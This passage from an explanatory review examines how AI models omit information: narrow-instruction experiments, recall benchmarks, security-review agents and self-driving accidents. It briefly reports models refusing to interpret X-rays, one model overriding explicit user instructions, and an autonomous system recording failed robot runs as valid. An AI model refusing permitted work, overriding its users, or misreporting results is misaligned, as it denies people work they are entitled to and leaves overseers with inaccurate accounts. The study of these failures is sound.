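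The images were also chosen rather carelessly. An audit after the experiment found two duplicated scenes, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment among the 12 images. Removing them hardly changed the results. In a pilot with real X-rays and no added objects, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. Shin gives no reliable rate for real findings because the judges often disagreed about them and some models refused to interpret the X-rays.

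### Short answers and one exception

Another experiment suggests that the omissions depend on how much the answer covers. Using 24 of the radiology texts, Shin asked the models zero, one, two or three specific questions about the nodule. The models reported all the dangerous findings when asked no questions, but almost none when asked one. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reporting 0% with one question to 88% with three. The average response also grew from 189 characters to 1,046, which left more room for an unrequested warning. Length isn't the whole explanation, since the OpenAI models stayed at 0% with one, two or three questions.

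Shin then gave the 24 texts to three larger models. GPT-5, a reasoning model, reported none of the dangerous findings under either narrow instruction, so reasoning before answering does not by itself solve the problem. However, GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, which left only 9 usable pairs of responses for the focused instruction and 21 for the exclusive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the dangerous findings.

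Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting between 83% and 96% of the findings under the narrow instructions. It introduced one as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". Shin then gave a harsher instruction, prohibiting other findings and safety caveats and warning that mentioning them would count as failure. Opus 4.8 still reported 96% of the findings.

Shin concludes that the company behind a model matters more than the model's size, perhaps because companies weigh following instructions against reporting dangers differently. However, the comparison doesn't separate company from age, since the OpenAI and Google models all date from 2025 or earlier, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came out in 2026. Newer OpenAI and Google models might behave more like Opus 4.8, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with current models.

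### Did the models merely obey?

An obvious objection to the whole study is that the models did what they were told. This is true for the exclusive instruction. A model told "do not mention anything else" complies by mentioning nothing else, so a report rate of zero doesn't show whether it registered the pneumothorax. One can argue that a medical system should disobey such an instruction, as Opus 4.8 did, but that is a separate question.

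The objection is much weaker for the focused instruction. A doctor who asks a colleague for a detailed work-up of a nodule would expect to be told if the colleague had also read about a collapsing lung. A model that omits it follows the wording of the request but misses its purpose. The four models in the main experiment also received identical wording and reported from 8% to 53% of the findings, so the instruction alone did not determine the answer.

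Shin gives two replies. First, instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people, who miss the gorilla because someone asked them to count passes. Shin therefore sees following the instruction as the mechanism of the effect, not a rival explanation for it. Second, Shin argues that obedience makes the problem worse, because the more faithfully a system carries out a badly chosen task, the more completely the unrequested finding disappears.

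The second reply seems right for anyone deciding whether to rely on the system. The first is less convincing, because the people in these experiments say afterwards that they did not see the gorilla. Shin compared separate responses to different instructions, and that comparison cannot distinguish a model that never processed the finding from one that processed it and left it out. Asking "Did the description mention anything else urgent?" after the narrow answer would not settle this either, because a language model can reread the text. Researchers would need to look at the model's reasoning or internal activations. Shin accepts that the mechanism probably differs from the human one and claims only that the behaviour is similar.

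The distinction affects the remedy. If a model leaves out the finding because it takes the request too literally, adding a sentence that asks for anything urgent might be enough. The study did not test that instruction, although most users would try it first. Shin cites related work by Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that models that go along with a flawed request, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture, can often identify the flaw when asked explicitly.

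Other limits affect how far the numbers generalise. Shin is the only author, and language models did all the judging apart from Shin's spot checks. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a test subject, although rescoring its responses with the other judge alone hardly changed the rates. The 64 texts come from only eight nodule descriptions and eight findings, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent cases would. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the focused condition runs from 0.00 to 0.23 for GPT-4o and from 0.33 to 0.73 for Haiku. Both intervals are wide but far below 1.00.

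### A second model with an open question

Shin also tested a repair. GPT-4o mini wrote a nodule report for each of 24 texts and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report and its original text, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out. This open-ended critic restored the missing findings in all 24 cases.

Shin also ran the critic on 24 matching texts with no dangerous finding, because a critic that flagged every report would also have scored 24 out of 24. It raised three false alerts. One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about reassuring statements the report had left out. None reported an emergency that didn't exist. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 such reports a day would get about 125 unnecessary alerts.

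The result looks much better than those of Fox and colleagues on clinical notes, but the task was much easier because each of Shin's texts had only one dangerous finding beside the nodule. The critic's task was also almost the same as the open condition of the main experiment, where Sonnet 4.6 had already reported practically every finding, so a poor result would have been surprising. With only 24 cases, a critic that missed one finding in ten would still restore all of them about 8% of the time.

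The experiment shows that a user can keep the narrow task and recover much of what it hides by having a second model do a separate review under an open instruction. But the review can only recover findings that the second model reports.

Shin's proposed standard for certifying such systems has a similar limit. It would require a system with a narrow task to report a fixed share of the dangers it reports when asked openly. Suppose a model finds 10 of a project's 20 risks under an open instruction and 9 of those 10 under a narrow one. It would score 90% and still miss 11 risks. The test counts only the risk missed because of the narrow instruction. Counting the 10 missed under both instructions requires an independent list of the project's risks.

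### Clues that the question does not mention

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its results as inattentional blindness, but it did not vary the instruction. Its benchmark has 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each story contains a clue that the question does not mention, and the right answer has to fit both the question and the clue.

Suppose a story mentions that a woman's dog-sitter has cancelled, and the question asks what she would do if it rained on her hike. The right option might have her take a raincoat and bring the dog. One wrong option would have her take the raincoat but leave the dog with the sitter, and another would combine the raincoat with something irrelevant.

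Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 21 models, chose the right option 67.9% of the time. It handled the explicit question correctly in 91.4% of cases and the clue in 76.5%. Individual models ignored the clue altogether about 9% to 20% of the time. Cai and colleagues emphasise Gemini's lower "consistency" of 42.8%, the share of stories for which it got every version of the question right. This is better than it sounds, because a model that is right 67.9% of the time would get three unrelated questions all right only about 31% of the time.

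Prompting the models to write their own questions about the story's sentences before answering raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points across ten models. The researchers also rewrote the stories to state the clues openly. This helped, but the models still did much worse than when they had to deal with only one piece of information, so some of the errors come from the difficulty of combining two pieces, whether or not one is hidden. *MixRea* has no second instruction for comparison, so it supports the claim that a narrow task causes omissions less strongly than Shin's experiment does.

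### The gorilla in the data

A narrow question can also hide a finding by making a step in the analysis seem unnecessary. The biologists Yanai and Lercher gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. A plot of steps against body mass index would show a waving gorilla. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps, and then to say what else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

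Of the 19 students with a hypothesis, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without one. Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but this figure is an odds ratio. Among students without a hypothesis, 64% found the gorilla, compared with 26% of those with one, so they were about two and a half times as likely to find it.

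The sample is small, and the p-value of 0.034 is only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated that the data are about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes students miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand should then be about 86% confident in the effect. Wagenmakers and Gronau consider the effect plausible but want a larger experiment.

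The students with hypotheses often missed the gorilla because they never plotted the data. They could test all three hypotheses with formulas alone. Critics objected that the experiment distracted the students on purpose, as a magician would. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answer that they wanted to test distraction by hypotheses, and that the gorilla only showed who had plotted the data. Their answer seems fair. The students with hypotheses were also invited to look further, but this did not make up for the narrow start.

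### Language models and the same dataset

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes an informal trial in which Gohel gave the dataset to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both drew a scatter plot and summarised averages and correlations, but neither mentioned the gorilla. When Gohel uploaded an image of the plot, GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern" and Claude said the data looked artificial, but neither recognised the shape. A month later, *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* (2025) described much the same outcome with OpenAI's data-analysis tool, which drew the gorilla and then reported a significant difference between men and women.

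These trials provide little evidence about narrow instructions because Gohel used only the open version of the task, with no narrow condition for comparison. The models may also have worked from the code and numbers without looking at the finished image. In an online discussion of the post, *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?* (2025), readers who began a new conversation with the image had more success. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking identified a monkey, and GPT-4o described a cartoonish figure that it identified as a gorilla or monkey when asked. Other readers got answers of Baby Yoda and Pepe the Frog. Some readers suspected that the earlier discussion of statistics had steered the models in Gohel's trial away from the shape, which would be a kind of narrowing, but nobody tested this systematically.

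Models have since become much better at reading charts that contradict their expectations. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch and Altman (2026) secretly altered well-known datasets so that the plots showed something unexpected. In 2025, models that correctly read most plots with neutral labels almost always failed on the altered ones, apparently because they described the trend they expected. The best score on the altered plots rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The failures on the gorilla dataset are therefore poor evidence about current models.

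Models still struggle with subtler problems. The software company Posit (2026) built a follow-up test in which a model plots data with a realistic flaw during an ordinary analysis. For example, someone may have filled in a few values along a straight line. A model gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?" The best models scored 16%.

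This scoring helps answer a question that Shin's experiment left open. A model that noticed every flaw but mentioned it only when asked would score 50%, so reluctance to volunteer information cannot explain most of the failures. Posit blames the models' vision, because they reliably mentioned the same kinds of flaw when these were slightly more obvious. Models that added an unrequested fitted line to the plot were also much less likely to notice the flaw. The line may have covered part of the evidence, or drawn attention to the trend as the hypotheses did for the students.

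Obvious failures can go unreported too. *Agon* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that treated videos of robot experiments as normal evidence and kept reporting the runs as valid, although the videos showed grippers closing on empty air. In another case, a trained robot controller never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, and every attempt was recorded as a normal completion. A person watching the videos would have seen the problem at once. These are observations from use, and they do not show whether the system was unable to recognise such failures or its task never prompted it to check.

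## Answers checked against independent lists of what should be there

In the experiments described so far, researchers either planted a gap in a document or changed the instruction. They can also ask a model an ordinary, open-ended question and compare its answer with a reference list. This measures recall, the share of items on the list that the model included in its own answer. The list may come from a database, from experts, or from problems that people discovered later, and its source limits what the comparison can reveal.

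### Questions with many right answers

A database can supply the complete answer to a question such as which directors have made at least two films with the actor Saoirse Ronan. In *DEEPAMBIGQA*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 such questions from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. For the Ronan question, a program finds her films, looks up their directors and keeps those who appear at least twice, which gives Joe Wright, Greta Gerwig and Wes Anderson. A language model then turns these steps into a question in plain English.

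Half of the questions contain an ambiguous name. One asks which films the cast members of *City of God* have directed. Two films have that title, and the reference list has two answers for the 2002 film and four for the 2011 film. A model that correctly gives both answers for the 2002 film and none for the 2011 film has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 2/6, or 0.33.

Ten models answered the questions using a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the average results for four of them. "Exact" is the share of questions for which the model gave all the right answers and no wrong ones.

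| Model | Precision, clear names | Recall, clear names | Exact, clear names | Precision, ambiguous names | Recall, ambiguous names | Exact, ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

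Precision exceeded recall for all ten models on both kinds of question. The exact scores make the models look worse than they are, because the average question has about nine or ten answers and a model fails if it omits even one. But GPT-5 still left out about half of the correct answers to the ambiguous questions, although about nine in ten of the answers it gave were correct.

### Answers that the search never reached

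Ji and colleagues examined why answers were missing. In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved did not contain all the right answers. In 12%, it left out an answer it had retrieved, compared with over 30% for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. (A failure can fall into several categories, including one for misuse of the search tool.) Stronger models therefore make better use of what they find, but their searches still miss many answers.

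The search tool may explain some of the missed answers, since it used a fairly small retrieval model. But GPT-5 could have searched better with the same tool. When the researchers had it list the possible meanings of a name before searching, its recall on ambiguous questions rose by 0.13. Having it extract the relevant passages from the documents raised recall on the other questions by only 0.02, as one would expect if most of the missing answers were never in those documents. Letting models directly query Wikidata, the source of the reference list, lowered GPT-5's recall on ambiguous questions to 0.12, mainly because models wrote faulty queries.

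Poor retrieval can't explain omissions when the right answers are already in the prompt. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes, including multiple-choice questions with several correct options. These asked, for example, for a gene's synonyms or the proteins related to it. Precision was again almost always higher than recall. Across the models, F1 correlated with recall at 0.96 to 0.97 and with precision at 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the type of question. F1 is calculated from both, so it had to correlate with each to some extent, but the difference suggests that models scored differently mainly because some found more of the right answers than others.

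Huang and colleagues suggest that the models gave only the answers they were most confident in. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure confidence. The gap between judging items and listing them, described in the section on planted omissions, could produce the same pattern.

Giving a model relevant documents does not always help either. For questions about the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, the researchers supplied abstracts of papers about each gene. Average precision stayed about the same, but recall fell and the models produced more terms that are not in the vocabulary. The models seem to have copied striking phrases from the abstracts instead of translating them into standard terms.

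### Turning a research report into a score

No database lists everything that a long research report should contain, so evaluators write a rubric, a list of points that a good report would make, often with a weight for each. A grader, usually an LLM judge, checks which points the report makes. The score is the total weight of those points divided by the total weight of all points in the rubric.

Dong, You and colleagues (2026), in *Super Research*, used this method for 300 difficult questions from ten fields, which language models drafted and experts screened. The rubric for each question is a graph with three levels: facts, insights that rest on facts, and overall conclusions. A fact has a weight of 1. Every other point has a weight one higher than the heaviest point that directly supports it. The score for coverage is

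coverage = 100 × total weight of the points in the report ÷ total weight of the points in the graph.

Suppose the graph for a question about a project's risks has ten facts, three insights based on them, and one conclusion based on the insights. Each fact has a weight of 1, each insight 2 and the conclusion 3, so the total is 10 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 19. A report with six facts and one insight scores 100 × (6 + 2) ÷ 19, or about 42. A report with four facts, all three insights and the conclusion scores 100 × (4 + 6 + 3) ÷ 19, or about 68. Without weights, they would score 50 and about 57, because the first includes 7 of the 14 items and the second includes 8. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a large influence on how the reports compare.

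Gemini Deep Research, a Google system that searches the web and writes long reports, had the highest coverage of 12 systems, at 33.15. It included about 28% of the facts, 39% of the insights and 23% of the conclusions. The lowest score was 10.47. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored lower (23.44) than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool (27.02).

The scores are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how complete their reports are. A score of 33 does not mean that the report left out two thirds of what a reader needed. AI agents researched each graph, sometimes consulting 1,000 or more web pages, and experts then edited the result. One graph that the researchers show has 551 points, far more than most readers would want. A report also gets no credit for a relevant point missing from the graph, although two good researchers could easily follow different leads on such open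 questions.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the score responds to small omissions. They took 120 reports and made two altered copies of each, one with one to three facts or insights removed and one with a similar number added. Scores based on the graph moved in the right direction in 57% to 80% of cases, compared with 15% to 22% for an LLM judge that rated breadth and depth from 0 to 10. The test gives the graph an advantage, because the added facts came from it and a rating out of 10 often stays the same after a small change. But the result agrees with the study of clinical notes by Fox and colleagues, in which checking facts one by one caught omissions that an overall score missed.

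The systems in *Super Research* are fairly old, and newer ones score much higher on other tests. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that the information company Thomson Reuters trained for professional work, compares ten models on long research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8% on legal research and 85.8% on tax research, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 84.5% on journalism. Thomson Reuters' own model scored 88.9% on legal research, 82.4% on tax research and 80.9% on journalism.

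These results come from the company's own tests. The comparison gives one percentage per task and no separate figure for completeness, so 90.8% does not measure the share of relevant legal points that a report contained. The difference from *Super Research* does not show how much completeness has improved either, because the questions and scoring differ.

### What specialists find missing

A percentage doesn't show what kind of information is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to question a system about papers they had written. Each expert asked 12 questions about three papers and commented aloud on the answers. The experts knew what their papers contained, so they could recognise omissions without a written list.

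All ten noticed incomplete answers. The table shows how many noticed each kind before the researchers gave them a checklist of possible errors.

| What the answer left out | Experts who noticed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The main point of the paper | 8 |
| Details below the level of general concepts | 8 |
| An essential part of a definition | 6 |
| A whole relevant section | 4 |
| The connection between a table or figure and the text | 4 |
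| Important references or source material | 2 |
| One or more of several papers | 1 |
| Events in a sequence | 0 |

The system used Mixtral 8x7B, the small open model that also did poorly in AbsenceBench, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often current models leave things out. The kinds of omission will probably stay relevant longer than the numbers.

In an earlier stage of the study, an expert asked about the limitations of a modelling approach. The answer discussed computing requirements in general but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Another answer, about how engineers tested microphones, correctly named all four types of measurement but omitted the calibration settings, equipment and test conditions. The expert considered the description misleading without these details. A rubric with one point for each type of measurement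 would have given this answer full marks.

The system also told one expert that a paper did not provide specific numerical results, although the results were in a table on page 8. This kind of answer is worse than an ordinary omission because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

### Vulnerabilities that people confirmed later

Databases and experts can only supply what somebody already knows when the test takes place. In computer security, researchers can use problems that people discovered after the code was already in use. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this at Airbnb. They took confirmed vulnerabilities from three sources:

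- the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities
- penetration tests, in which outside security firms try to break into the company's systems
- reports by its own security engineers

Each vulnerability had a record of the code change that fixed it, so it must have been in the code just before that change and gone just afterwards. A language model checked both versions, and the researchers kept 49 cases in which it recognised the vulnerability in the old version but not in the new one. For 40 vulnerabilities, they also identified the change that introduced the problem. A language model suggested candidates and a person confirmed them.

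This gave them two tasks for an AI agent. In one, the agent reviewed the change that had introduced the vulnerability, as it would before developers accepted new code. In the other, it inspected all the files in the software's repository as they stood just before the fix. The agent was not told whether there was a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 then compared the agent's findings with the original report and judged whether acting on those findings would have largely solved the problem.

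The researchers ran each task with the company's standard prompt for that task, then again with a version that GPT-5.5 had revised based on the cases the agent missed. The table shows the share of known vulnerabilities that each model found.

| Model | Code changes, original prompt | Code changes, revised prompt | Repositories, original prompt | Repositories, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
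| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 44.9% |

With the revised prompts, the best model found about 57% of the vulnerabilities in code changes (95% interval 42% to 72%) and 69% of those in repositories (56% to 81%). The revisions made no clear difference, and the researchers tested the new prompts on the same cases they had used to write them. Each result comes from a single run. After correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on code changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have helped it.

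The repository result may also be too favourable because the agents started from a fixed list of files to audit, which the researchers at one point describe as modified files. If the later fix changed these files, the agents had been shown roughly where to look, and an unguided search of the repository would probably find less.

### Full reports and empty ones

With the original prompt, Sonnet 4.6 missed about 14 of the 49 vulnerabilities in repositories. The researchers describe nine of these cases in detail. The model reported findings in all nine, with an average of five per case. In one case, the vulnerability exposed private messages through an endpoint, where other programs can send requests to the software. Sonnet 4.6 made eight findings about missing permission checks on five related endpoints, but none about that one. An engineer who received this report would have had many problems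 to fix and no reason to suspect that the most relevant one was missing.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri argue that a security agent should behave this way, because it reported what look like real problems, and that counting these cases as failures undervalues it. That is a fair point about the agent's usefulness. But nobody confirmed the extra findings, since the study did not measure precision, and the known vulnerability would still have stayed in the code.

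When the agents missed a problem in a code change, they usually reported nothing. This happened in 74% of the missed cases for both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and in 90% for Opus 4.7. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a single file. The prompt probably contributed to these silent failures, because it restricted the review to problems that the change had introduced and told the agent to prefer missing theoretical issues over raising false alarms. As in Shin's experiment with radiology reports, the instruction may have led the model to leave out problems it could have reported. However, the two tasks also gave the agents different material, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

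### What all three models missed

Some failures were specific to one model. In three repository cases, GPT-5.5 read the file that contained a well-known unsafe way of loading data, which can let an attacker run their own code, and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged it. A company could cover such a gap by using both models, but that would not help with the four classes that all three consistently missed:

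- **Business logic and resource exhaustion.** The code runs as written, but someone can abuse its rules or overload the system.
- **Known vulnerabilities in outside components.** The agent has to match the version of a software library against a public database of vulnerabilities.
- **Sensitive data fields.** The software reveals a field that the company considers internal.
- **Long chains of data.** A user's input passes through several services before it reaches a dangerous operation.

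These classes probably need different remedies. The agents had no tool for looking up known vulnerabilities, and the code did not show which fields were internal, so they would have needed more information even if they had read the code perfectly. For long chains, the relevant code was available, but the agents did not follow the data far enough. The researchers attribute the failures on business logic partly to models and prompts that focus on permission checks. If so, a broader instruction might help. They did not test any of these remedies, and there were so few cases in total that each class can include only a handful.

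### Hardware reviewers that rarely miss a bug

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in hardware design, where engineers describe digital circuits in code before manufacturing them. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of short descriptions of circuits, one correct and one with a bug, and confirmed the labels by simulation. Each of 12 models received a specification and one version from a pair, and had to say whether that version was correct or buggy.

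The models judged buggy designs 1,368 times and missed 59 bugs, so they caught about 96%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, made 30 of those misses. The same models wrongly rejected 325 of 1,368 correct designs, or 24%, which makes the high recall less impressive. GPT-4.1, for example, missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. The best models did well on both measures. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct designs.

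A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Mahmud had other models, with some human checking, review the explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the models caught. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect, so the models caught and correctly explained roughly 90% of all the bugs.

Many of the false alarms came from models that gave their verdict before their reasons. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms.

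*RTLReviewBench* also provides evidence that planted errors make reviewers look better than they are. Most of its bugs are real mistakes that language models made when trying to write the circuit. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had versions with an artificial bug, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases, but the artificial one in only 9 of 504. Tests with planted omissions may overrate reviewers in the same way.

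### Why the two results differ

Both studies tested Sonnet 4.6. It missed 2.6% of the hardware bugs, but with the original prompts it missed about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in code changes and 29% of those in repositories. The choice of models therefore can't explain the whole difference.

The most likely explanation is that the hardware reviewers had a much narrower task. Each design was 6 to 134 lines long and came with a specification of what it should do. A reviewer could check the design against it one requirement at a time, much like checking a clinical note against a list of facts. Airbnb's agents had no such specification, so they had to come up with possible vulnerabilities themselves and then search a large body of code for them.

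The bugs may also have been easier to find than the vulnerabilities at Airbnb. Most came from Qwen2.5-Coder models attempting a public set of exercises, and the reviewers may have seen the correct solutions in training. The vulnerabilities at Airbnb had already got past the developers who wrote and approved the code, and who had presumably removed many of the obvious ones.

The scoring and instructions also differed. A hardware reviewer got credit for answering "buggy", while a security agent had to identify a particular vulnerability. Since about 94% of the hardware explanations were right, the looser scoring can explain only a small part of the difference. Airbnb also told its agents not to report low-confidence findings, while the hardware reviewers could reject freely. That freedom probably helped the weaker hardware reviewers most, because the best ones caught nearly all the bugs with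 few false alarms. Giving the same models a large circuit without a specification would show how much the size and clarity of the task matter.

### What the lists leave out

Each of these recall figures is a share of a list, so errors in the list can distort it in either direction. *RTLReviewBench* originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud found that in six of them the supposedly buggy design worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, the reviewers seemed to miss about 8% of the bugs, almost twice the corrected rate.

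A list can also lack correct answers, as WordNet lacks some synonyms, and precision then looks too low. Ji and colleagues had people check a sample of 180 questions, and about 91% to 92% of the reference entries they checked were correct. *SciHorizon-Gene* makes a closed-world assumption for some of its questions. If the database records no synonym for a gene, the expected response is "no right answer", and a model that chose a real but unrecorded synonym would count as having made it up.

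Missing entries can also distort recall, though less obviously. A model's measured recall will be about right if it is as good at finding the missing problems as the listed ones, but too high if the missing ones are harder for it to find. This is a concern at Airbnb, whose list contains only the vulnerabilities that bounty hunters, testers and staff found. The ones they missed may well be difficult for a model too.

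The way the researchers selected cases may have made the list easier still. They dropped vulnerabilities that a language model could not clearly recognise in the old code, even with a description of what to look for. An agent working without that description would probably have missed most of them. For code changes, they also excluded vulnerabilities that arose from several changes together. Both decisions made the remaining cases more reliable but removed some of the cases where a blind spot was most likely. The graphs in *Super Research* have a similar weakness, since a point the AI agents overlooked could be included only if an expert happened to add it.

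Suppose a company's code has 100 vulnerabilities and people have found 50 of them. An agent finds 35 of these 50, but only 10 of the 50 that people missed. The company would measure a recall of 70%, while the true figure is 45%. To get the true figure, it would have to find the other vulnerabilities or estimate their number statistically.

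## Accidents and audits of deployed systems

People discover some blind spots only once a system is in use, through an accident or an audit of its ordinary output. The public records of two self-driving car accidents are unusually detailed and show at which step the software lost track of a person. The evidence on AI scribes comes from audits that compare their clinical notes with what people said in the consultations.

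### The death in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, which recorded no sensor or system failure.

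The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB calculated that full braking as late as two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time.

The software gave each detected object a label and predicted its path from a goal typical of that label and the object's earlier positions. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

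| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
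| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software needed the discarded positions to calculate how fast an object was approaching the car's path. If an object is 12 feet to the left of the path and half a second later is 10 feet away, it is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the path in another 2.5 seconds. But if the object's label changes between the two sightings, the software treats the second as the first sighting of a new object and cannot calculate its speed. Each change of label therefore erased the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic.

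By the time the software predicted a collision, only very hard braking could have prevented it. Uber had designed the software to wait one second in such emergencies, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres and the operator could take over. After that second, the hardest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce a collision's severity. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

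### Detection without the right label or response

Detecting an object, labelling it correctly and having a suitable response are separate abilities, and only the first worked in Tempe. The software detected the woman but never applied its "pedestrian" label to her. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

Two NTSB documents describe this second gap slightly differently. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (people who cross outside a crosswalk). The final report adds that the software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it had continuously labelled them as a pedestrian. A correct, stable label might therefore have been enough, even without a goal for jaywalkers.

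Researchers have proposed an "other" label as a remedy for classifiers' blind spots, but here it made matters worse because Uber's software ignored objects labeled "other" unless they were directly in the car's path. The repeated changes of label were also a sign of uncertainty, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car in response.

Uber's operators told the investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing between crosswalks, and their training covered such situations. The software discarded earlier positions and gave jaywalkers no goal by design, so more training data alone would not have corrected either behaviour. Uber later changed both and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The new version contained other changes, so the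 simulation does not show which one made the difference.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had switched it off during tests because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When a British research centre recreated the accident with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

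### The dragging accident in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

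The taxi labelled and tracked both the woman and the other car correctly until the first collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the taxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that they might hit each other. After the other car hit the woman, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. It sent a braking command because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead, but it did so only a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

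The software then misclassified the collision. Just before impact, the laser sensors could detect only one of the woman's legs, and the software placed her at the side of the taxi instead of in front of it. It therefore initiated a manoeuvre to pull over instead of an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath.

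A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. The taxi stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

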